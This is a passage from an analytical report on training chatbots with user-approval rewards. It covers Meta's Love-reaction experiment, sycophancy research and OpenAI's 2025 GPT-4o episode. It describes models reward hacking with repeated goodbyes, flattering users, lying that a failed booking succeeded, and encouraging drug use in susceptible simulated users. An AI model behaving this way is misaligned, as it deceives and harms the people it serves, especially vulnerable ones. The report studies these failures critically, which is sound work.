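### The live test and the scores behind it

Meta assigned users at random to one of the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. Love reactions rose from 0.1% of responses to 0.1097% with the moderate version, a 9.7% increase, and to 0.128% with the aggressive one, a 28% increase.

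| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on Love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Love reactions per million responses | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Visible reward hacking, according to Meta | No | No | Yes |

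(The helpfulness and safety figures come from fixed sets of prompts, not from the live test. False refusals are refusals of acceptable requests.)

The moderate version's gain in Love reactions is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 18.7%. Meta's calculation treats every prompt as independent, although Meta randomised users rather than prompts, and one enthusiastic user can give many hearts. An interval that accounted for this would probably be wider and may include zero. The aggressive version's gain is much more certain, with an interval from about 19% to 37%. Among the most common uses, the largest increases came in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship.

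The researchers report that the helpfulness score fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score has no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score would change nothing about the models but would turn the 16% loss into about 2%. The gaps between scores are more informative. Meta trained the helpfulness model on annotators' choices between pairs of responses, so the function σ from the first section can convert a gap into the probability that annotators prefer one response to the other. If the gap were the same on every prompt, annotators would prefer the baseline to the aggressive version about 56% of the time, and to the moderate version about 52% of the time. On average, the aggressive version was noticeably but not drastically less helpful.

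### Which changes Meta wanted and which it tolerated

The most visible change was in tone. Responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and an automatic sentiment classifier rated them as more positive. Their length hardly changed. The researchers welcomed the new tone and hypothesized that it contributed to greater engagement. They had chosen hearts partly because users gave them to encouraging messages, so a more cheerful chatbot was close to what they wanted.

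Meta's researchers treated the lower helpfulness and safety scores as costs. Some tradeoff seemed unavoidable to them, and they thought the moderate version struck a healthy balance between helpfulness and Love. That version's losses fit the description of an accepted side effect, which a developer does not seek but knows about and keeps for the sake of something else. The researchers were less frank about the losses in the paper's introduction, which describes gains of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", although the version that gained 28% lost 16% of its helpfulness score.

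The evidence on safety is more mixed. Safety violations rose by about 1.4 percentage points in the moderate version but no further in the aggressive one, which had three times the weight on Love. False refusals fell slightly in both. Both versions may have become slightly more likely to comply with requests, which would fit a reward model that gave refusals low scores.

Only the repeated goodbyes counted as reward hacking. In the published examples, a user types gibberish and the aggressive version says goodbye, then repeats it after each further message. The researchers say this happened most often when a prompt was unclear or gave no clear instruction. They wrote that this and similar "friendliness hacks" put a hard limit on how far they could optimise for Love reactions.

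### Testing the line around "bye"

The researchers explain the goodbyes as the model exploiting surface features that go with positive feedback, without providing the underlying quality. That explanation fits the cheerful tone about as well, because exclamation marks are also a surface feature, and P[Love] rewarded them without measuring whether the answer was true.

The goodbyes also seem to account for few of the extra hearts. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The aggressive version produced about 20,800 more of these messages per million responses than the baseline. At twice the usual rate, they would bring in about 21 additional hearts, out of a total increase of 280. Most of the increase must have come from other changes, most likely in tone. So if winning hearts through surface features counts as a hack, the researchers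 applied the term to only a small part of the hacking.

They may instead have meant that the moderate version said goodbye too rarely to count. But its goodbye rate rose from 0.72% to 2.0%, which is more than 60% of the rise in the aggressive version, and the figures show no threshold between 2.0% and 2.8%. The appendix also compares sample responses from the moderate version and the baseline. In one sample, a user greets the chatbot, and the higher-scoring response is to say it was nice chatting and wish the user a wonderful day. The researchers comment that some responses "feel reward-hacky".

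The researchers distinguish the two versions by repetition. They saw the aggressive version say goodbye again and again, and did not see the moderate version do so. Their label, "visible reward hacking", is accurate in the sense that it describes what people noticed when they read the conversations. Reading conversations is an easy way to catch absurd behaviour, but it is less useful for deciding what the reward caused, because a milder form of the same behaviour goes unflagged.

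Chatbots may also repeat themselves because they copy earlier turns in a conversation. In their later work on Meta's character chatbots, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that their reward model scored, so that it could not reward them. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier turns. A chatbot may copy its own goodbyes in the same way. If so, its first uncalled-for goodbye is better evidence of a bad reward than later ones.

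A better test is whether the goodbye suited the conversation. The researchers come close to this in their suggested remedy, which is to optimise for Love only if the helpfulness score stays high. They expect this would allow "bye" when a user is ready to leave, but not over and over. Applying the test would mean counting goodbyes in conversations that the user had shown no sign of ending, but Meta published only the overall rates, which include proper farewells. Training on Love reactions gave users no new reason to leave, so the near-tripling of goodbyes in the moderate version probably includes many misplaced ones, though some may be farewells that the baseline would have worded differently.

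An exploit is behaviour that raises the reward but defeats the developer's purpose in choosing it. Meta chose hearts as a sign of satisfaction that went with retention, and dismissing a user who has just said hello serves neither. By this standard, a misplaced goodbye is an exploit in either version, though the aggressive version produced more of them. The cheerful tone isn't an exploit if it made users more satisfied, as the researchers supposed, but they did not test this separately from the hearts. The loss of helpfulness is a cost, not an exploit. If helpfulness were the goal, however, Laidlaw and colleagues' definition could count even the moderate version as reward hacking, because it scored below the baseline.

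### Why approval and engagement came apart

Users often gave a heart to close a conversation, after the chatbot had helped them or wished them well. P[Love] scored each response separately, regardless of what happened next, so ending the conversation did not lower a response's score. Training therefore favoured responses that sounded like endings. Both versions trained on Love ended responses with follow-up questions, such as "How can I help you further?", about half as often as the baseline. In one sample, a user says that their day is going badly. The baseline response ends by asking what is on the user's mind, while the higher-scoring one ends with reassurance and a list of resources.

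The regression could not have revealed this problem because it compared users, not responses. Someone who enjoys Meta AI may send a heart when saying goodnight and come back the next day. Hearts would then correlate with retention across users, even though this person sends them at the end of conversations. Ending a conversation sooner gives the person no extra reason to return.

An earlier experiment shows that it matters whether a signal requires the user to reply. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tested BlenderBot, a small Meta chatbot that later models have far surpassed. The chatbot drafted 20 responses, and a classifier trained on past conversations picked one. When the classifier predicted whether the user would reply at all, the share of controversial responses rose from 17% to 24.5%, and the share of unfriendly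 ones rose from 9% to 12.5%. Pang and colleagues suggest the chosen responses may have provoked users into answering. When the classifier predicted a joyful reply of at least five words, controversial responses fell to 8.5% and unfriendly ones to 6%.

The joy signal resembles a heart, but it required the user to write back, so a goodbye that ended the conversation would have scored zero. The share of responses that sought information from the user rose from 32.5% to 49% under this signal, whereas follow-up questions halved under Meta's hearts. The two experiments used different models and counted questions differently, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it fits the explanation that hearts rewarded endings because users could leave one without replying.

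Fewer follow-up questions are not necessarily bad for users. Someone who has the answer may be glad to stop, and a closing question can be a way to keep people in the app. The researchers seem to have judged the goodbyes mainly by engagement. They wrote that such hacking may improve short-term preference "at the benefit of long-term user engagement", presumably meaning "at the cost of". But they did not publish conversation lengths or return visits for the three versions. The drop in engagement is a reasonable inference from how the chatbots behaved, but the live test did not show it directly.

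### What the study did not measure

The missing retention figures matter because retention was a main reason for choosing hearts. The researchers list retention and trust as signals to explore in future, and note that long-term outcomes like retention can be much harder to model. A short test might not have detected a difference in retention anyway, because the regression found only a weak link between hearts and retention.

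The researchers also did not report how often the three versions gave false answers, so they could not show that the cheerful tone was harmless, and there is some reason to doubt that it was. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a University of Oxford study, found that training five models, including two of Meta's Llama models, to sound warmer and more empathetic made them give more wrong answers, including problematic medical advice and support for conspiracy theories. That training was designed to produce warmth and did not use Love reactions, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But Meta's reward model could hardly recognise false answers, so it would have done little to prevent a similar loss of accuracy.

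Above all, the study did not measure users' welfare. Hearts rose most in conversations about relationships and companionship, where a pleasing answer and a good one can easily differ. A person who complains about a partner may give a heart to a response simply because it takes their side. The study did not follow up with users, measure their dependence on the chatbot, or report separate results for people who might be vulnerable. It also can't show what users thought of the 99.9% of responses that got no heart. Meta's internal review board judged that the research posed minimal risk, but the published results can't confirm this.

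### What Meta has published since

The study does not report whether Meta released either Love-trained version to all users after the test. The closest later account concerns the character chatbots, for which Nie and colleagues tried five predictors, including one for Love reactions. To filter training examples, they kept only the two that predict a thumbs-up and continued conversation. They say these two performed consistently and reliably, but give no separate reason for dropping Love. Using the two together may have helped with endings, since a goodbye that earns a thumbs-up makes another message less likely.

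Some Meta researchers have also looked for more informative signals than Love reactions. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes training models on users' follow-up messages, such as requests for more detail. In the public collection of ChatGPT conversations used for the study, 26.5% of user messages were further attempts that included some feedback, and only 1.25% were praise. A correction shows what was wrong with an answer, while the absence of a Love reaction does not. The paper reports a research experiment, not how Meta trains its assistant.

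By July 2026, Meta AI ran on a newer model. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives it a score of 49.2 on an internal sycophancy test, where lower is better, down from 57.9 for the previous version. The score measures the finished model's behavior, so it cannot show whether Love reactions were used as a reward in training.

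## Establishing which harms a developer could foresee

A developer cannot accept a side effect that it had no way of knowing about. To conclude that a company tolerated flattery for better ratings, a reader therefore needs to know what the evidence showed when the company trained its model. April 2025 is a useful cut-off because OpenAI released its GPT-4o update that month. Published research establishes only the minimum a company could have known, since it also has its own test results and warnings from staff.

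Foresight also comes in degrees. A developer may know that rewarding approval tends to produce flattery without being able to predict how much flattery there will be or whom it will harm.

### Preferences for agreement in 2023

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined why five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all now long out of date, tended to agree with their users. They used a public dataset in which crowdworkers had compared pairs of responses for helpfulness, and had GPT-4 describe 15,000 of these pairs in terms of 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic. They then used a regression to estimate how well each feature predicted the crowdworkers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors, though not always the best.

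The effect was modest, as no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful responses had an advantage too. The crowdworkers leaned towards the more agreeable of two otherwise similar responses, but they did not prefer flattery to truth in general.

It was less clear how this preference would affect a model during training. When the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 picked the best of up to 32 responses, the chosen responses were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 repeated users' mistakes more often, and its feedback on users' work depended more on whether they liked the work. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

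The same reward model also scored sycophantic and truthful replies to people who believed common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic reply higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, it usually scored the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.

By October 2023, a developer could know that people somewhat favour replies that agree with them, and that a reward model can learn this preference. That evidence came from paid crowdworkers, though, and someone rating advice about their own marriage has more reason to favour the reply that takes their side.

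### Training on simulated thumbs-ups

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a developer trains directly on users' ratings. The paper came out in November 2024, and its revised version in February 2025, two months before the GPT-4o update. The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training. They used the same model to play the users, except that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings in the setting about advice on trying something harmful. They repeated these steps:

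1. The chatbot talks with simulated users, whose opening situations come from a pool of about 128,000.
2. The simulated users rate the conversations, and the researchers keep the best as thumbs-ups and the worst as thumbs-downs.
3. The researchers train the chatbot on these ratings with a method called KTO, which can learn from single ratings and doesn't need pairs of responses to compare.
4. The updated chatbot starts the next round.

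The researchers tried this in four settings.

| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish and leave out the consequences |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | No mention of the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on trying something harmful for the first time | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
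| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. This surprised the researchers, because the starting model behaved well in nearly all the settings and KTO could only strengthen responses the model happened to produce. They got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

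In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy-style talk, where many people would value a hard truth. So the researchers made most users reward good advice and only a small share reward encouragement of harmful wishes. Even when that share was 2%, the chatbot learned to encourage those wishes in the susceptible users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It responded to hints about the user's character, such as signs of being gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result held even when the descriptions of these users did not call them gullible.

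The majority, 98% of users, could not outvote the other 2% because the majority never saw the harmful answers. Suppose that harmful encouragement earns a thumbs-up from susceptible users and a thumbs-down from everyone else. A chatbot that treats all users alike does best by giving good advice, which pleases 98% of them, but one that can tell the groups apart can please everyone by encouraging only the susceptible users.

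For the same reason, ordinary tests can miss the problem. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on a toxicity benchmark and on sycophancy tests from Sharma, Tong and colleagues. The scores often hardly changed, even for models that behaved badly with every user. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the therapy chatbot scored the same after training as before.

### Why safety data and judge models helped only partly

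Other parts of training may not cancel out these effects, even if a developer expects them to. Williams and colleagues mixed two public safety datasets into the training data, making up as much as 75% of it. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. The reduction was probably small because general safety examples rarely resemble the particular conversations in which users reward harm, so a model can learn from both without much conflict.

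The researchers also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried several versions of this filter, including one with written principles and one that scored harm on a five-point scale. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In therapy-style talk and political questions, the judge caught most harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that passed. In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed much of the harm because it was subtle. Filtering stopped the booking chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot instead learned to ask users whether they really wanted to travel in such weather, which is harder to recognise as manipulation.

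After this experiment, a developer could not assume that a safety dataset or an automatic judge would prevent any harmful behavior that users' ratings encouraged. But the experiment did not show that safeguards always fail, and a stronger judge might have caught more.

### How far simulated users can be trusted

The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers designed the simulated users' flaws, so it can't show how many real people would give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that encouraged their drug use. Williams and colleagues concede that their simulated ratings don't represent real feedback in every setting. They call the advice setting unrealistic because simulated users who chose the harmful action went on to have a good experience.

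The researchers conclude that if some users reward harmful answers and the model can recognise those users, training is likely to exploit them. This condition is fairly plausible, because people like validation, often rate advice before its consequences appear, and can't see whether a booking tool failed. The researchers did not test this on real people, partly because of the expense and partly because exposing people to such chatbots raises ethical concerns.

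The size of the effect is even less certain. In the main experiments, simulated approval was the only reward, whereas OpenAI and Meta combined users' reactions with rewards for other qualities. A company that gives approval a small weight should expect a weaker effect, but it can't calculate from these experiments how much weaker.

Later work with simulated audiences has the same limitation. El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), published six months after the GPT-4o update, describes models that learned to win over audiences in sales and elections. With one kind of audience, misrepresentation in sales pitches rose by 18.0% on average, and populism in election messages by 19.3%. Both measures also rose with a second kind of audience, but the overall results varied by audience and by the harm measured.

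### When approval does not increase flattery

Some evidence available before April 2025 contradicted the 2023 findings. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) asked a model for feedback on poems and measured how much more often the feedback turned positive when the user claimed to like the poem than when the user claimed to dislike it. This gap shrank when they used Starling-RM, a public reward model, to choose among more drafts. They suggest that Starling-RM may not have learned to favor sycophancy, either because it was too small or because it was trained only on AI-generated preferences. The gap widened when they chose drafts with UltraRM, a larger reward model trained partly on human preferences.

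The Starling-RM result is a good counterexample to the claim that all preference-based training makes models more sycophantic. It is weaker evidence about thumbs-up data, because Starling-RM did not learn from people's choices.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when the increase should happen. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let *A* be 1 if a response endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't, let *r* be the response's reward, and let β be the strength of the optimisation. If training reaches its theoretical optimum, the share of responses that endorse the belief changes by

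Cov( A, e^(βr) ) / E[ e^(βr) ],

where the covariance and the average E are over the responses the original model would give. Sycophancy rises if endorsing the belief goes with high reward, and falls if it goes with low reward. Under weak optimisation, it is enough to compare the average reward of responses that agree with the average reward of responses that correct the user.

Suppose a model endorses a false belief 30% of the time, and an endorsement scores 0.5 more than a correction. The share of endorsements rises to 41% with β = 1, 54% with β = 2 and 76% with β = 4. If the model had started at 1%, β = 4 would raise the share to only about 7%. The same small preference can therefore produce very different amounts of flattery, depending on the starting model and how hard the developer optimises.

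The paper came out after the GPT-4o update, but it builds on a formula for optimal policies that researchers had known for over a decade. A developer in 2025 could have used the simple version as a test by scoring agreeable and corrective replies to false claims before training. The test is less reliable under strong optimisation, because a few flattering replies with exceptionally high rewards can reverse the result.

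More recent studies also question how much of a finished chatbot's sycophancy comes from preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training. Most of the sycophancy was already present once the models had learned from example responses. Preference training raised it in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. Studies may disagree partly because they treat different behaviours as one. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that models already defer to a claim in the prompt after pre-training, but that the tendency to give up an answer when the user objects arises mostly in later training.

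These findings make it risky to blame users' ratings just because a chatbot flatters people. Comparing the chatbot with the version from before the ratings were added gives much better evidence. But the findings don't show that approval is a safe reward. The models in Yang and colleagues' study learned from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, not from ordinary users' thumbs-ups. And if a model already flatters people before preference training, an approval reward has more flattery to amplify, as in the example that starts at 30%.

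The preference for agreement also varies with who is choosing, so a developer could not judge the size of the problem from somebody else's preference data. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a 2026 Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two responses to the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in the crowdworker dataset used by the 2023 study, 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote between two responses, and 1.5 points in a dataset designed to capture diverse values across five countries. Much of this was harmless, because the users were often right. But when users made an invalid moral claim, those on Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while those in the five-country dataset preferred the less agreeable one by 2.3 points.

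### What flattering answers do to people

All this concerns what chatbots write. Most experiments testing whether flattery harms the person who reads it came after the GPT-4o update.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on personal disputes. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute where most people thought the participant was in the wrong, then read either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the majority. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. On seven-point scales, those who got sycophantic replies felt more in the right, by about 2 points in the imagined disputes and about 1 point in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about 1.4 and 0.5 points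 respectively.

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality and were more eager to return. Because the researchers assigned the replies at random, this is strong evidence that people can prefer worse advice. But the experiments measured intentions right after the conversation, not whether anyone later apologised.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. By the end, users of a sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social contacts than users of a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The effect was small, and they did not spend less time with other people. They also came closer to preferring the chatbot to friends and family for personal advice. In a separate test, 500 people tried three unlabelled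 chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to.

But more flattery does not always win more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policy questions and 198 get feedback on emails, each using one of four versions of the same model. One version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, two were instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the ordinary version had no special instructions. In the policy discussions, people rated the accuracy-first version 0.78 points lower on respect than the ordinary one and 0.64 points lower on satisfaction, on five-point scales. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one, which was already quite agreeable. People didn't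 exchange more messages with the sycophantic versions either.

Each version had only about 50 participants, so small differences could have gone unnoticed. The instructions also changed the chatbot's tone, which may explain some of the low ratings for the accurate version. Still, the results suggest that approval may level off once a chatbot is agreeable enough. If so, ratings from real users would make existing flattery hard to remove, but might not push a chatbot to the extremes that Williams and colleagues saw with simulated users.

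In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 877 people read other people's conversations with chatbots. These readers liked chatbots that seemed excited to talk but disliked ones that fawned. Ratings might reward enthusiasm more than open grovelling, which fits the exclamation marks in Meta's Love-trained versions. But people may tolerate fawning more when it is directed at them.

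### Ratings from real users

Real ratings provide a check on the simulations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act against their values. Such conversations got thumbs-ups more often than the average rated conversation. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, severe cases of each kind made up fewer than one in a thousand.

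Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs also had above-average ratings. When users had acted on the chatbot's advice and showed signs of regret, the ratings were well below average. So a rating can reflect harm, but only if the user notices the harm before rating. This supports the simulated experiments' assumption that people often rate advice too early. It doesn't prove that users preferred the harmful replies, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated different ones.

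The researchers did not train a chatbot on these ratings, but they did test one of Anthropic's ordinary reward models, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. Using it to choose among up to 32 drafts did not change the rate of such harmful replies much. Broader training data may have weakened the bias in users' ratings, but it didn't produce a reward that clearly discouraged these replies.

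The evidence from real users does not show whether training a chatbot on their reactions harms them. Meta trained on real reactions without measuring users' welfare. Anthropic's researchers looked for harm in rated conversations, but they did not train on the ratings.

### What was predictable by April 2025

| Effect | Published evidence | Predictable by April 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| More agreement and praise | October 2023, crowdworkers' choices | In kind, as a likely result |
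| Serious harm to a few susceptible users | November 2024, simulated users | In kind, as a possible result |
| More factual errors from a warmer tone | July 2025, trained models | Only as a guess |
| Users surer they are right and less willing to make up | October 2025, experiments with people | Only as a guess |
| Less satisfaction with other people | May 2026, three-week trial | Mostly in hindsight |

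The July 2025 entry is an earlier version of the University of Oxford study on warmth, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). Warmth training raised the error rate by about 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief. A careful developer might have suspected earlier that warmth training increased errors, but could not have cited these figures.

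Developers could have foreseen an increase in return visits. Chai Research had shown in 2023 that selecting responses for engagement could bring users back, and a company that chooses models by their return visits is trying to get this result. There was much less published evidence on whether those visits reflect dependence.

The size of an effect was hard to predict from published work but often easy to measure. Meta, for example, could estimate changes in both Love reactions and helpfulness without a live test. Before releasing a new model, a company could likewise compare it with the old one on conversations in which users are wrong. A developer can therefore reasonably say that it couldn't have known before training how flattering a model would be, but this claim is much less reasonable once the trained model can be tested. The claim remains reasonable for harm to a small group, which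 average scores can hide.

Meta could also have avoided some surprises by checking its own data. Anyone who had read the reward model's top-scoring responses before the chatbot's training began would have seen many farewells, and could have suspected that the chatbot would say goodbye repeatedly. No earlier study would have led them to expect this.

Hindsight can also make the early warnings look clearer than they were. In April 2025, a developer who read the literature would have found mixed results for Claude 2, reduced sycophancy with a public reward model, and alarming results from simulated users with built-in weaknesses. Flattery was therefore a known risk of training on approval, and developers had reason to test for it, but the evidence did not show that a severe case was inevitable.

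## Establishing what the developer knew and decided: GPT-4o in 2025

OpenAI had evidence beyond the published research. It made several decisions about GPT-4o between April 2025 and February 2026, and it may have made an honest mistake in one and knowingly tolerated flattery in another. A reader therefore has to judge each decision by what the company knew at the time.

OpenAI explained the April update twice within about a week, in a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and in a longer, more technical post-mortem published on 2 May. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously, for an investigation that Khaleej Times reprinted. The Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) quoted an internal memo and people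 who had worked on the model. Low (2025) reposted that article on a blog as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

OpenAI has an interest in calling the episode a mistake, especially because it faces lawsuits over GPT-4o. Employees who objected may remember their warnings as clearer than they were. OpenAI has not published the test results and messages behind its decisions, so most claims about its motives are inferences.

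| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | GPT-4o becomes ChatGPT's default model | Reporting |
| March 2025 | Users email OpenAI's leaders about extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT | Reporting, with a named executive |
| Late March | OpenAI releases the version known internally as GG | Reporting |
| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases the next version, HH | OpenAI; the name comes from reporting |
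| 27 April | Altman calls recent updates too sycophantic, and OpenAI edits the chatbot's instructions | Altman's post; OpenAI |
| 28 April | OpenAI starts going back to the previous version | OpenAI; reporting identifies it as GG |
| August | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o, which OpenAI then restores for paying users | OpenAI and reporting |
| October | OpenAI sets a goal of 5% more daily users | Employees, through reporters |
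| 1 December | Altman calls for "better use of user signals" | A memo quoted by reporters |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT | OpenAI |

### User preferences before the April update

OpenAI was training GPT-4o on users' preferences well before April 2025. According to Schechner and colleagues, ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day, and the company trained the model on their choices. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions that relied heavily on it improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where people pick the answer they prefer from two models. One person who worked on the model described the effect on daily users as a "wow" bump.

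So OpenAI had evidence that user signals could make a model much more popular without making it noticeably better at science. That alone doesn't prove the model was flattering users, because people also prefer clear writing and a pleasant layout when they compare responses, and a science test measures neither. But it did give OpenAI a good reason to find out what users were responding to.

People who worked on the model told Schechner and colleagues that some employees had warned that overusing these signals could make it unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them in later updates. The reporters date the warnings only as "earlier" and do not say who received them or what kind of harm the employees had in mind. A warning that the model might agree too readily with someone who is losing touch with reality would be much stronger evidence of what the developer knew than a general worry about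 chasing popularity.

Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, put the point more strongly. She told the New York Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." Her concern went back to 2020, when OpenAI staff argued over whether to let the companion app Replika use the company's technology. Her statement is good evidence that people at OpenAI had discussed the general danger for years, but it doesn't show whether the managers who approved a particular update in 2025 expected it to cause harm.

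### The thumbs-up reward

Besides a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the April update included fresher data and better use of memory. OpenAI added the ratings because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Its early assessment was that the changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

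Employees gave the New York Times a simpler account. They said teams had reviewed the components of the update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI also blamed user feedback, but was more cautious about how much of the change it explained. The company has not published how much weight it gave user ratings, or a comparison of the same model trained with and without them.

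OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy in its release process. The checks behind "beneficial individually" could show that a change improved coding or pleased users, but not whether it made the model more sycophantic. The thumbs-up reward may already have been a problem before OpenAI combined it with the other changes.

OpenAI knew before training that sycophancy was a risk in GPT-4o. It said in its post-mortem that it had discussed the risk "for a while", and its published rules already discouraged the behaviour. Yet it added the new signal without checking for sycophancy, the side effect most closely associated with it. It could have given the signal a smaller weight, or compared versions with and without it on conversations in which the user is wrong. The evidence suggests that OpenAI misjudged a known risk rather than chose to make the chatbot more flattering, since nobody has reported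 that anyone there wanted that.

### The decision to release HH

Engineers picked the finalists for their scores on intelligence and safety. In A/B testing, HH stood out because users preferred it and were more likely to return daily, according to four employees. By then, return rates had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

These results were weaker support for HH than they looked. OpenAI says that such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better ratings, so favourable ratings were to be expected.

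The rise in return visits also weakens OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback." OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. But HH also did well on daily returns, which are a somewhat longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, so measuring returns instead of ratings would not have stopped this release.

One check did raise doubts. Before each release, experienced staff talk to the new model and judge how it feels, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Accounts of what they reported differ, and this is the main factual dispute in the case. In the post-mortem, OpenAI wrote that some testers thought the model felt "slightly off", that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The employees who spoke to the New York Times gave a more specific account. A member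 of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team found that HH felt off, was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

These accounts can both be true. The team may have discussed sycophancy on Slack without entering it in the formal test results, or the people who approved the release may have received only a summary. The Times mentions the Slack channel before it describes the release, but doesn't say when the channel was created. If decision-makers had read detailed complaints about flattery, they released the model knowing about the fault, but if they had heard only that it felt slightly off, they took a risk by releasing it despite a vague warning.

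OpenAI considered withholding the update, HH, because of "the subjective flags of the expert testers", even though the evaluations and A/B tests looked good. It released HH because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

Delaying the release by a week or two would have given OpenAI time to test for sycophancy. According to the Times, OpenAI was already working on such a test, and its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI could also have tried another of the finalists, or retrained HH with less weight on ratings. Editing the system prompt, the chatbot's written instructions, would have taken even less work. OpenAI did this two days after completing the release, and said the edit was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly.

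There is decent evidence that the severity of the flattery was an error. OpenAI expected what it called a fairly subtle update, and it began to undo the release within three days of completing it. A company that had knowingly chosen that level of flattery would probably have defended it for longer. But the reversal followed public ridicule. One user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". The reversal therefore doesn't show what OpenAI would have done about milder flattery that users enjoyed and did not complain about.

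The commercial setting may have mattered too, but the evidence is thin. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a Financial Times report from 10 April that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. That could help explain why OpenAI didn't wait for a sycophancy test. But the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, so the usual tests might not have caught the problem even with more time.

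### Why OpenAI went back to GG

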